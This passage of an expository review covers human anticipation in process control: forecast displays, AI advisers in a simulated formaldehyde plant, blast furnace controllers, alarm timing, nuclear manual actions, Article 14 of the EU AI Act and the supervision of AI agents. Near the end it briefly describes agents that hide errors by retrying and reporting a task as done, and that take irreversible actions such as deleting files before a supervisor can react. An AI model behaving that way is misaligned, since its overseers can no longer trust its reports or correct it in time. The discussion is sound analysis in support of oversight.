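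Adhitya and colleagues then divided the students into three groups by total score. The top group had an accuracy of 0.94 both with and without warnings, and answered 14 seconds sooner with them. The bottom group answered 12 seconds sooner with warnings, but their accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Judging from the overall averages, the middle group's accuracy stayed at about 0.7, so the overall drop came entirely from the bottom group.

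There is only weak evidence that warnings harm the people who understand the process least. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from the same scores they were comparing, and did not report a significance test for the drop. Students in the top group had lost at most half a point out of four, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen much in either condition.

The mouse-click records are more suggestive. With warnings, the bottom group opened 3.8 trend graphs per fault instead of 5.75. A larger share of those graphs showed relevant variables, 89% instead of 78%, which Adhitya and colleagues take as a sign that the warnings focused attention. But these figures imply that the group opened fewer relevant graphs, roughly 3.4 per fault instead of 4.5. These students may have been following the warnings from one variable to the next when they needed to look more widely.

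The students could not act on their diagnosis, and in a real plant a quick diagnosis is more useful if it leads to a quick remedy. Adhitya and colleagues propose a further experiment in which participants correct the fault and are scored on how long the plant stays in an abnormal state. This score would reflect both speed and accuracy, since a fast but wrong diagnosis would prolong the abnormal state.

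It would also show whether the warnings come early enough for the remedy to work. In the runaway reactor, the operator has to start the emergency cooling by minute 11.6. A warning 28 seconds before the alarm limit would arrive after minute 16, when the temperature was already 37.5 °C above normal and nothing the operator did could take effect in time. For the fouled cooler, the warning would have to come at least 30 minutes ahead to leave time for the standby cooler.

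Warnings given further ahead are harder to get right. This experiment did not test wrong warnings, since all 19 predicted alarms in the scored faults sounded. It also did not test an alarm flood, because the column could produce at most eight alarms for one fault. Even so, nearly half the students rated the amount of information as more than they wanted.

### When the forecast is wrong

A forecast can go wrong because the model no longer matches the plant. Suppose scale on the steam coil has reduced the heated tank's gain from 2 °C per point of valve opening to 1.5 °C, and nobody has updated the model. The operator opens the valve by 5 points. The temperature will settle at 67.5 °C, but the display shows it rising to 70 °C. An hour later, the thermometer reads 67 °C and is hardly moving, yet the display still shows a rise to 70 °C. Each new forecast starts from the latest reading, so it looks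 up to date, but it still uses the old gain.

Warner describes how timing errors in a model affected automatic aircraft landing in work by Chestnut, Sollecito and Troutman. A model that responded faster than the aircraft made the aircraft overshoot, and one that responded too slowly made the whole system sluggish. Warner expects people to cope with such errors better than an automatic controller does, because they can learn how the forecast tends to be wrong. But learning this takes repeated experience of the same error, which operators don't get when the plant has recently changed.

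Faults that the model leaves out are more dangerous, because the forecast can show no problem while one is developing. In the fouled cooler, the valve is 90% open at minute 80 and the reactor is at 70 °C. If the model includes the reactor and its controller but assumes that the cooling surface gets no dirtier, the predicted temperature stays at 70 °C indefinitely. If the model assumes that fouling will continue at its present rate, the forecast shows the temperature starting to rise in 20 minutes. The computer can produce the second forecast only if an engineer thought of fouling beforehand.

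Kelley later worked on a display that addresses part of this problem by comparing earlier predictions with what then happened. Ten minutes after the valve move in the scaled-up tank, the display would forecast 66.9 °C for minute 30, but the actual reading would be 65.4 °C. An operator who sees both values can tell that something about the tank has changed, even though 65.4 °C is a normal temperature. Goillau reports that in simulations, such displays helped people diagnose system changes faster and more accurately. On these displays, a forecast error serves as a warning, much like a temporary alarm that sounds sooner than the operator expected.

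Even a perfect model cannot include disturbances that have not happened yet. Goillau studied this with 15 students who had to keep two unsteady pointers between 45 and 55 on their scales despite random disturbances. The students could see only one pointer at a time. They worked with no forecast or with forecasts of 5, 15 or 30 seconds, which came either from the simulation itself or from the cruder method of extending the curve, this time without the noise.

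At best, forecasts from the accurate model cut the average time outside the limits by about 70%, and those from the crude model cut it by about 40%. When the pointers responded slowly, the crude forecast was almost as good as the accurate one, though students worked the controls harder when using it. This is encouraging for process plants, where good models are expensive and most variables move slowly.

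With fast pointers, the most useful length of the accurate forecast shrank from about 23 seconds to 15 and then to about 10 as the disturbances grew. The disturbances changed roughly every 10 seconds, so the next one often invalidated the far end of a 30-second curve. All but one of the students said they steered by the end of the curve, the part most likely to be wrong.

### Showing how wrong it might be

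A single line doesn't show how quickly a forecast becomes less useful. One remedy is to draw the most likely path between the highest and lowest plausible paths, forming a band that widens further into the future. The width of the band can change what an operator should do. Suppose the best estimate is that the runaway reactor's deviation from normal doubles every 5 minutes, but the true doubling time could be anywhere from 4 to 6 minutes.

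| Doubling time | Time to reach the limit | Latest start for emergency cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 13.3 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 19.9 minutes | 14.9 minutes |

An operator who sees only the middle forecast, and not the whole range, may reasonably wait until minute 10 for a second opinion without knowing that this could already be too late.

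People do not necessarily use a range well, though. In another of Goillau's experiments, students scheduled hot steel ingots through the furnaces of a simulated steelworks, using a display that showed the interval in which each batch was likely to arrive. Moderate uncertainty made their schedules worse. When Goillau increased it further, performance improved again because the students stopped using the predictive aid as he had intended. They seem to have trusted the forecast most at moderate uncertainty, when it was still believable but inaccurate enough to mislead them.

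That experiment did not compare people who saw the interval with people who saw only a single arrival time, so the interval may still have helped. It does show that operators face a hard decision even when a display represents uncertainty accurately. In the reactor, starting the cooling at minute 8 is safe for every doubling time in the range, but it ruins a batch unnecessarily if the temperature would have come down by itself. After ruining a couple of batches this way, an operator may wait a little longer before cooling the next one.

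## AI forecasts and advice in control rooms in the 2020s

An operator who has ruined two batches by acting on a forecast may want more help. A computer that predicts the reactor's temperature could also recommend whether to start the emergency cooling, or start it automatically. In recent years, researchers and companies have built systems that forecast, advise or act, some using machine learning and some using older mathematical methods.

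What the operator has to foresee depends on the machine's role. If the machine only forecasts, the operator still has to work out what each action would do and whether the forecast leaves anything out. If it recommends an action, the operator has to foresee the result of following the advice, which can mean repeating the work the machine was supposed to save. If it acts, the operator has to foresee what it will do next and when it will reach its limits, as the controller of the fouled cooler does at minute 100.

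### An adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers in Turin, Dublin and elsewhere tested an AI adviser on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. They divided 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI adviser |
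|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | On paper | No |
| 2 | Ranked by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Ranked by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked by priority | On screen | Yes |

After 30 to 45 minutes of training, everyone dealt with three faults, starting with the easiest:

1. The pressure controller on the methanol tank fails. Methanol keeps flowing out, so the participant has to let in nitrogen by hand to keep the pressure up.
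2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime.
3. A temperature controller in the cooling section fails and sets off a flood of alarms. The control room cannot repair it, so the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating until the end of the 18-minute test.

The adviser combines two methods, which Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain. One is an influence diagram, a network that links possible faults, instrument readings, actions and outcomes. Experts supply the links, and the computer uses the readings to calculate how likely each fault is. It then scores each action:

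expected value of an action = sum over all possible faults of (probability of the fault × value of the action if that fault is present)

Suppose such a diagram gives a 30% chance that the cooler is fouling. Starting the standby cooler costs 10 units either way, and not starting it costs 100 if the cooler is fouling. The expected value is −10 for starting and −30 for not starting, so the computer recommends starting. It would do so for any probability above 10%. An operator who sees only the recommendation might think the computer had found fouling, even though the diagram gives fouling only a 30% chance.

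The diagram sorts readings into bands, so it can recommend only a range for a valve setting. The second method, reinforcement learning, supplies an exact value. A program tries valve settings on the simulated plant and loses points for each degree or unit the process is off its set point. Over many attempts, it learns which settings lose the fewest points. As a safeguard, the adviser shows the exact value only if it falls within the diagram's range, and otherwise shows just the range.

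Participants saw the result in a box on the screen, which gave the likely cause and a short list of steps. The box sometimes named the cause before any alarm, so the adviser provided forecasts as well as recommendations.

### Faster, with little change in who failed

*Managing the unexpected* compares the results of 87 participants. For the first two faults, people with the adviser reacted and recovered sooner than people with on-screen procedures alone, and set off fewer alarms. For the second fault, they also kept the plant in a safer state. For the third, they acknowledged more alarms but showed no other clear difference. The share of people who failed did not differ significantly between these two groups for any fault.

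The adviser group also received better overall performance ratings for the first two faults, but these add little information because they are just the recovery times sorted into three classes.

The researchers estimated each group's chance of success by fitting two statistical models to the same data. One was a Bayesian network, which links variables through probabilities, and the other was logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. Nearly everyone succeeded with the first fault.

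| Group | Fault 2, network | Fault 2, regression | Fault 3, network | Fault 3, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unranked alarms, paper | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| 2: ranked alarms, paper | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| 3: ranked alarms, screen | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| 4: ranked alarms, screen, adviser | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

For the hardest fault, the adviser group comes third in one model and first in the other. The regression has a single weight for the group number, so it treats the groups as steps on a scale from 1 to 4 and would have trouble showing that group 2 did best. The network does not have this problem, but with about 21 people in a group, the gap between 52% and 31% is only four or five people. For the third fault, neither moving from paper to screen nor adding the adviser changed the failure rate significantly, so the data hardly support what *Managing the unexpected*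 suggests, that paper procedures with ranked alarms may work best in complex situations. Ranking the alarms, which needs no AI, did reduce failures.

### Which behaviour went with success

The same analysis examined which records of people's behaviour best predicted a correct response. The network predicted success or failure correctly in 89.5% of cases, while always predicting success would have been correct in about 72%.

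The number of alarms was the strongest predictor of success or failure, followed by which fault the person faced. But alarms sound because the plant is going wrong, and the researchers counted them over the whole test, so the count is partly a record of failure rather than an early sign of it. Reaction time, the delay before a person's first control action, did not predict success. This makes the faster reactions people had with the adviser, one of its main benefits, less impressive.

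In the regression, people who opened more diagrams of the plant failed less often. Abbas and colleagues found that people with the adviser opened fewer diagrams on average, and interpreted this to mean that the adviser helped them act early. It could also mean they checked less. *Managing the unexpected* found no significant difference between the groups in the number of diagrams opened, so there is little evidence for either interpretation.

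Abbas and colleagues also had a computer predict when an operator would fail. Their model used the plant's readings, the alarms and the operator's on-screen actions to divide each test into hidden states, one of which appeared only when people went on to fail. They report 95.8% accuracy for the third fault, with warnings well before the failure. They propose that such a system could alert the operator or a supervisor, or ask permission to take over. Operators would then have to anticipate when the system might predict that they would fail.

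### Less work and less awareness

Abbas and colleagues also compared workload and situation awareness in the two groups with on-screen procedures. Averaged over the three faults, people with the adviser reported less workload, but their situation awareness was lower on both measures, and the consequences for the plant were nearly the same for both groups. During the alarm flood, their accuracy fell and their workload rose. The paper's abstract reports increased situation awareness, contrary to the paper's own comparison. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off between performance and awareness. They note that studies of two earlier advisers for nuclear plants found good results for speed and workload but did not measure situation awareness.

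One of the two measures came from questions the experimenters asked during each test. Last, they asked what the participant thought would change in the system after the action just taken, and why, which is unusually close to a direct test of anticipation. However, they combined the answer with two others into a single score, and those two questions differed between the groups. People without the adviser had to say which alarm needed checking first, while people with it had to say what the adviser's message was about. The lower score is therefore a reason for concern, but it does not show that the adviser made people worse at foreseeing what the plant would do.

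*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports the experimenters' observations. Several people did not notice the adviser's message at first, and some skipped crucial steps in it. Many preferred the ordinary procedures and used the adviser only when they were short of time. Some tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the adviser.

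Some of the trouble came from the delay between a control action and its effect. The procedures did not always specify how long to wait, and people under time pressure were tempted to react at once. Others decided that their action was not working and switched to another procedure, sometimes the wrong one. People made the same mistakes with the water bath and the paper machine, but this time they had written instructions. An adviser could prevent some of these mistakes by adding one line to each step with the expected timing and size of the effect.

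The third fault shows another limit of advice. To keep the reactor's temperature down, the learning program recommended constant, abrupt changes to the cooling while the participant also had dozens of alarms to attend to. A machine can make such changes easily, but a person reading them off a screen will always be late. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the machine act by itself in these conditions or leaving the person to handle them manually, but the experiment didn't test either option.

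### A furnace that responds after three hours

The formaldehyde plant responds within minutes, whereas a blast furnace takes hours. Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues (2026), in *A Human–Machine Interface for Efficient and Stable Blast Furnace Operation*, describe a typical furnace that is 40 metres tall and produces about 10,000 tons of molten iron a day. Iron ore and coke, a fuel made from coal, go in at the top in layers. Hot air and powdered coal go in through nozzles near the bottom, and the metal comes out at about 1,500 °C. Nobody can directly measure conditions inside the furnace. If the metal is too hot, the furnace is wasting fuel, and if it is too cold, the molten waste becomes thick and hard to drain. If the metal solidifies inside, recovery takes more than a month.

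Extra coal begins to raise the metal temperature only after about three hours. Extra coke takes six to eight hours, because it first has to sink from the top of the furnace to the level of the nozzles. An earlier paper, *Automatic Control of Hot Metal Temperature* (Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues, 2022), put the delay for coal at four hours and explained why it occurs. The powdered coal enters cold and uses up oxygen that would otherwise have burned coke, which is already hot. The gas near the nozzles therefore cools at first, which delays the rise in metal temperature.

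An extra kilogram of fuel per ton of metal eventually raises the temperature by about 2 °C. If the metal is 10 °C too cold, the right correction is 5 kilograms of coal per ton. An operator who adds this amount, sees no change, and adds it again after one hour and after two will have added 15 kilograms per ton before the first addition has any visible effect. The metal will end up 20 °C too hot.

The two delays also interact. Operators like to save money by replacing some coke with coal. If coke takes eight hours to have an effect and coal takes four, the operator should add the extra coal four hours after cutting the coke. An operator who changes both together will get metal that is too hot at first and then returns to normal, and may meanwhile have made another correction. On an eight-hour shift, the person who cut the coke could have gone home before the cut affects the metal temperature.

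### From guidance to automatic control

The Japanese company JFE Steel first gave its operators forecasts. Its guidance system predicted the metal temperature eight hours ahead, using a physical model of the furnace adjusted to match recent measurements, and the operators decided how to respond.

The company then built a controller that adjusts the coal itself, by the following steps:

1. Predict the metal temperature for the next ten hours if nobody changes anything.
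2. Repeat the prediction with 10 kilograms more coal per ton of metal. The difference between the two shows what coal will do, and when.
3. Find the changes to the coal rate over the next hour that best keep the predicted temperature within 5 °C of the target, from four hours ahead to ten.
4. Make the first of these changes, and begin again with new readings.

The first four hours do not count in step 3 because no change to the coal could affect them.

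JFE's engineers wanted operators to understand the controller, so they made it behave as an operator would. It changes the coal rate in whole numbers, by 2 to 5 kilograms at a time, and leaves the rate alone if the temperature is predicted to stay within the band. These restrictions should make the controller easier to predict.

In a five-day record from the real furnace, the controller timed its changes correctly. Operators cut the coke at hour 48, and about four hours later the controller raised the coal target by 20 kilograms per ton. When operators increased the coke at hour 92, the controller lowered the coal target by the same amount, again about four hours later. The metal stayed within 20 °C of its target temperature throughout.

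Before the controller was introduced, operators kept the metal hotter than necessary as a precaution. With it, the average error fell by 4.6 °C, and very cold metal did not become more common. Hashimoto and colleagues calculate that this saves 2.3 kilograms of fuel per ton of metal and cuts carbon dioxide emissions by 20,000 tonnes a year. They compared periods before and after the change, so other differences between them may have contributed, but the result comes from a working furnace rather than a simulator.

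Operators still set the coke, the air and the added oxygen, so they do more than monitor. But the controller works poorly when conditions change rapidly, such as during a restart after a stoppage. Operators then have to control the coal themselves after long periods in which the controller has done it for them, which is the irony Bainbridge described. The 2022 paper measures only the metal, so it cannot show whether operators are losing their skill at controlling the coal or how well they predict what the controller will do.

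JFE's controller predicts the temperature from equations for the furnace's chemistry and heat, not by machine learning, so an engineer can display the curve that led to each change. The learning program in the formaldehyde plant produces a valve setting directly, without predicting a curve first. If such a program ran a real plant, its supervisors would need a separate forecast of the effects of its actions.

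### Trying out an action first

The 2026 interface, a form of exploratory prediction, returns the decision to the operator. The operator enters a possible change to the air, coke or coal, and the screen shows how four results would develop. This is useful because nearly every action affects more than one of these results.

| If the operator increases | Metal temperature | Production | Pressure drop | Carbon per ton of iron |
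|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | No clear change | Rises | Rises | No clear change |
| Coke | Rises | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Coal | Rises | Falls | No clear change | Rises |

The pressure drop is the difference in gas pressure between the bottom and the top of the furnace. If it gets too high, hot gas can burst upward and damage the equipment. When it is near its limit, the operator can reduce the air, which lowers it at once but also reduces production. Adding coke lowers it more slowly and raises the metal temperature hours later, so the operator should plan to reduce the coal before then. The interface shows the operator these effects before they choose, and a diagram of the material and energy entering and leaving the furnace shows why they occur.

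Hashimoto and colleagues demonstrate the interface with a worked example of choosing an action, but report no trial with operators, so its benefits are plausible but unproven. In the older experiments, accurate forecasts sometimes helped people and sometimes made no difference, so even a good model may not help operators. The prototype also holds air moisture, air temperature and added oxygen constant, though operators adjust these in a real furnace.

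The paper argues that people are still in charge of furnaces because some of what happens inside is extremely hard to model, such as coal that fails to burn and raw material that crumbles, and this has prevented full automation. But the interface's forecasts also come from a model, and will be wrong in the same situations. The operator has to notice this, probably by comparing the last few forecasts with what the metal actually did.

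### When the advice is nearly always right

Automation bias means acting on a machine's advice, or on the absence of advice, without enough checking. Abbas and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on their adviser. Their indirect evidence is the lower awareness scores and eye-tracking records showing that people looked at the adviser's box more than at the procedures. They treat the learning program's suggestions as the best possible actions for these faults, so a participant who followed them without thinking would have done well. To measure automation bias, an experimenter has to make the adviser wrong some of the time and count how often people follow it anyway.

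They also looked closely at six people who had the adviser. Those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the ordinary procedures, and those with the least experience followed the adviser and ignored the rest. If this pattern held more widely, the people least able to recognise bad advice would be the most inclined to take it, but six people are too few to show that it does.

Checking an AI adviser's recommendations improves the average result only if the operator is very good at it. Suppose the adviser is right 95 times in 100. An operator who always follows it will also be right 95 times. A second operator checks every recommendation and catches half of the five bad ones, but wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. This operator will be right about 93 times, which is worse than not checking. If the second operator wrongly rejected only 2% of the good ones, they would be right nearly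 96 times.

The average is a poor measure for a plant, though, because the five bad recommendations will not all matter equally. They are likely to come in situations the adviser's designers did not foresee, and one of them could do more harm than all the others together, so the second operator might be worth having even with a score of 93.

Operators can check a warning from an AI system more easily than they can notice that one is missing. If the system has flagged every recent fault before the alarm, an operator may take the absence of warnings to mean that the plant is healthy. But if the designers left fouling out of the influence diagram, the system will show no warning while the cooling valve opens from 50% to 90%. The operator then has no recommendation to question and must think to check the valve unprompted.

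### What happens after the first day

Each participant in the formaldehyde study spent about an hour with the three faults, whereas a working operator would use the same adviser for years. Over that time, the operator could come to trust the adviser enough to stop checking it, or could permanently lose trust in it after a few early mistakes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials in which an algorithm helped people make decisions, most of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

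They define four effects that a trial should separate. The following figures are invented to show how these would apply to a control room.

| Operators | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Have never had the adviser | 70% |
| Are using it for the first time | 85% |
| Have used it for a year and still have it | 80% |
| Have used it for a year and have just lost it | 60% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 15 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change after a year's use among people who still have the adviser, here a loss of 5 points. The global effect is the sum of these two, a gain of 10 points. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the adviser with people who never had it, here a loss of 10 points. It is a version of the out-of-the-loop problem, and plant managers need to know its size before the adviser fails. The formaldehyde experiments come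 closest to measuring the immediate effect and give no information about the other three.

Some trials switch the advice on and off at random from one decision to the next. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give biased results, because someone who has had advice on earlier cases may decide the unaided ones differently. They tested this with three simplified models of behaviour, in which people grow too trusting, grow tired of alerts, or gradually learn when to rely on the algorithm. The models show what could go wrong in a trial, but they do not measure how quickly real people become biased.

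Their proposed design divides people into four groups. One has the algorithm throughout, one never has it, one gains it at staggered times, and one loses it at staggered times. For an industrial plant, the last group is the most valuable and the hardest to arrange, since a manager is unlikely to take a useful algorithm away from a crew during production. A training simulator would be a safer place to withdraw it.

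The method would need some changes for process control. It assumes separate cases, such as individual patients, in which each outcome depends only on the decision about that case. A furnace runs continuously, and its metal temperature in the afternoon depends on what the morning crew did with the coke. A crew working without the adviser could therefore benefit or suffer from decisions that another crew made with it eight hours earlier.

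## What human oversight of automation asks of anticipation

An operator with a good forecast, sound advice and years of practice is still no safeguard if the remedy comes too late. Any scheme that relies on a person to watch an automated process and step in therefore has to meet a timing condition:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + dead time < time left before harm

The runaway reactor's deviation of 4 °C doubles every 5 minutes and reaches the limit in 16.6 minutes. Suppose the operator takes 8 minutes to notice the rise, work out the cause and start the emergency cooling, which needs another 5 minutes to take effect. The cooling then works after 13 minutes, with 3.6 to spare. An operator who extends the trend in a straight line expects to have 65 minutes and sees no harm in waiting 10 before looking into it. The cooling then takes effect after 23 minutes, more than 6 minutes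 too late.

An experimenter can measure the left side of the condition with a simulator and a stopwatch, but the right side is a forecast, and small errors in it matter. If the deviation actually doubles every 4 minutes, the same operator has only about 20 seconds to spare.

The operator of the fouled cooler has far more time, 70 minutes, to start the standby cooler. But the temperature gives no sign of trouble, so the operator could take longer than that to notice the problem.

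### Alarms and process safety time

Engineers in the process industries already make this comparison. The industry association EEMUA defines two of the times involved. *Process Safety Time* runs from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if nothing prevents it. *Operator Response Time* runs from the alarm to the moment someone must act.

An alarm at 80% valve opening gives the operator of the fouled cooler only 10 minutes to respond, although the fouling began an hour before the alarm sounds. A high-temperature alarm leaves no time to respond, because when it sounds it is already at least half an hour too late to keep the temperature steady.

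Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, worked out such times for a distillation column in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. Their first estimate, counted from the alarm, is

process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − alarm setting) / rate of change

This is trend projection again, and with an alarm at 4 °C above normal and the reactor's initial rate of 0.55 °C a minute, it gives the same misleading 65 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow use the rate over the whole course of the event, which would give the right answer, but an engineer can calculate that rate only by knowing how the event unfolds. Akintoye and Harrow therefore check each estimate with a simulation of the plant.

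Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults. In one, the gas leaving a compressor heated up from 62 °C, with an alarm at 80 °C and a design limit of 120 °C. In the other two, pressure built up in a column or the liquid at its base drained away. They cite an EEMUA guide that recommends a minimum response time of about 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as safety protection. All three faults left operators much less time than that, so they concluded that none of these alarms could count as safety protection.

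The same recommendation is hard to meet for the runaway reactor. If the deviation doubles every 5 minutes from the start, the alarm setting determines the response time.

| Alarm setting above normal | Time until the limit | Time left to start the cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 5 minutes | None |
| 10 °C | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 5 °C | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2.5 °C | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
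| 1.25 °C | 25 minutes | 20 minutes |

An alarm would have to sound at 1.25 °C above normal to give 20 minutes' warning, and at 0.3 °C above normal to give 30. Ordinary fluctuations would set off such a sensitive alarm all day, and operators would soon stop trusting it.

Engineers also limit how much they rely on a person, even one who has enough time. The Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes alarms as low-integrity if they cut the risk of an accident by a factor of up to 10. An alarm meant to cut the risk further has to meet the standard for safety instrumented systems, the sensors, logic and valves that protect a plant, though that standard allows an operator to be part of the system.

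Suppose a reactor would run away once every 10 years. An operator who stops 9 in 10 runaways reduces accidents to one every 100 years, and an operator who stops 99 in 100 reduces them to one every 1,000 years. A safety study can assume the second figure, but nobody has watched an operator face the several hundred real runaways needed to verify it. ISA (2016), from the International Society of Automation, likewise objects that engineers can estimate human performance but cannot calculate it.

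### Manual actions that a nuclear safety case relies on

Nuclear regulators test the timing more thoroughly. A credited manual action is one that a plant's safety analysis counts on its operators to perform. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in guidance for its own reviewers (NRC (2016)), expects a plant's owner or designer to justify each one in four stages:

1. Calculate the time available from the way the plant responds. Estimate the time required by adding up small tasks, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump.
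2. Have people who did not make the estimate check it, for example by walking through the task.
3. Time all the crews on a simulator of the plant. Every crew has to finish within the time available, with a margin.
4. Keep checking over the following years that operators can still do it.

Reviewers look more closely if the margin is under 30 minutes. If crews cannot do the job in time, the owner should consider automating it. One acceptable margin is the time needed to recover from the worst single mistake an operator could plausibly make. The reactor operator has a margin of 3.6 minutes, so opening the wrong valve and taking 4 minutes to correct it would use up more time than is available.

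The NRC's *NUREG-1852* (2007), on actions that staff take around the plant after a fire, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if someone succeeds once in three attempts, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably in varying conditions. The time available must include a margin for differences between people and for delays caused by locked doors, stiff valve wheels, and smoke. By this standard, a demonstration in which one good operator saves the reactor with 3.6 minutes to spare is weak evidence that the action is reliable.

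According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after operators learn that a safety system has to operate. Automatic systems should handle anything that needs a faster response. The analysis must also include the time the plant takes to respond after the operator acts, which corresponds to the dead time in the reactor.

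ONR's reason for the 30 minutes is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need. An operator who needs longer must be given longer. Exceptions are possible for simple tasks, such as driving a crane. The driver is already controlling the load, can see the few things that might go wrong, and can respond to all of them by stopping.

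The runaway reactor fails ONR's test by a wide margin, because the operator has to start the cooling by minute 11.6. The same operator passed the simple timing condition with 3.6 minutes to spare, but the regulators' allowances for confusion, mistakes and slow crews add up to far more than that.

These tests also start from a signal. NUREG-1852 counts available time from a cue, and ONR counts it from when the control room shows that protection is needed. Regulators give operators credit for responding to an alarm, but not for foreseeing trouble before the alarm sounds. An operator who checks the cooling valve unprompted may prevent an accident, but a cautious safety analysis would not assume that the check happens.

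### What Article 14 requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight by law for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
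- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Several of these requirements depend on foresight, although the article never mentions prediction. An overseer can recognize unexpected performance only if they expected something else. Deciding in advance not to use a system in a particular situation means predicting that it will do badly there. To intervene usefully, the overseer has to know how much time is left. Interpreting an output takes less foresight, unless the output is itself a forecast.

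The article sets no minimum time for any of this. A company could give an overseer a clear display and a working stop button but only seconds to act. The requirement for a safe state does help, because stopping a machine may not stop the harm. If an AI system controls the runaway reactor's cooling, switching the system off leaves the reaction running, so the designer also has to provide for what happens next.

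These duties do not apply yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

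The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which determines whether the Act treats some industrial systems as high-risk. A system used only to optimise performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. So a program that reduces cooling water to save money would count if its failure could let the reactor overheat. AI in machinery now comes under separate machinery law, and Article 14 will not apply to it directly.

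*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the EU AI Act should only require awareness of automation bias rather than regulate the risk itself. They also object that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

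The nuclear procedure suggests a more demanding test. An inspector could give trained overseers realistic cases, including some in which the AI system is deliberately made to err, and measure how many errors they catch and whether they catch them in time. Repeating the test a year later would show whether they had lost the skill. This would cost much more than checking that a stop button exists, and it would still not cover errors that nobody thought to include.

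### The "human in the loop" label

Companies and officials often describe such arrangements as having a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase suggests safety but leaves the person's role unspecified. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with "greenwashing".

Wilson and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between control loops and information loops. In a control loop, information comes back from the process and instructions go out to it, as in Sheridan's early diagrams of supervisory control. In an information loop, a person only hears what is going on, as when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop". Wilson and colleagues think the phrase gives people the reassurance of a control loop even when a system offers much less. For example, when a system helps to make decisions about people, the person who approves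 a decision may never learn its result.

They also cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and the combination tended to fall short when the AI was better than the person. This is a demanding standard, because people working with AI can fall short of it and still do better than they would alone.

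*Humanwashing* is an essay that reports no new experiment, but its practical advice is sound. Anyone who hears that a human is in the loop should ask what effect that person has and what evidence there is for it. The same questions apply even when the control loop is real. The operator of the fouled cooler has the instruments and controls, and would plainly be in the loop on an engineer's diagram, but has no effect on the outcome until someone notices the valve.

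### From plant operators to supervisors of AI agents

AI agents are programs, now usually built on large language models, that carry out multi-step tasks such as changing software. A person who supervises one faces some of the same difficulties as a plant operator. An agent may misread an instruction at step 3, and the first visible sign may be a failed test at step 60. Good agents also rarely fail, so their supervisors get little practice at dealing with failure.

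Agents can mask problems too. An agent that meets an error may try several other methods and then report that the job is done. Like the controller of the fouled cooler, it keeps the visible result normal while using up time, money or safe options. A supervisor who sees only the result may not learn of the trouble until these run out. A display of retries and money spent would serve the same purpose as the cooling valve's trend.

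People who supervise agents lack much of what helps plant operators anticipate. A reactor's physics stay the same from one batch to the next, so an operator can learn its time constant. An agent has no such constant, and a new version may fail in different places from the old one. Nuclear operators hold licences, train on simulators and do the job full time, while the person supervising an agent may be new to the task and may be doing other work as well.

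The timing can also be worse. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and its supervisor needs 3 minutes to notice and understand a bad one. By then the agent has taken 60 more. If the bad action deleted the only copy of a file, closer watching would not have helped, because the loss was immediate. The deletion would have had to wait for the supervisor's approval.

Agents are easier to supervise than reactors in some ways. A supervisor can often pause an agent without harm, restore an earlier copy of its work and try again. Developers can also run the same agent on the same task hundreds of times, whereas a plant manager would not allow hundreds of runaway reactions for practice.

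Those repeated runs show that a forecast of failure is easy to misjudge. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines programs that monitor an agent and estimate whether it will fail, so that someone can stop or help it. The paper points out that such a program can appear to predict failure well just by recognising hard tasks.

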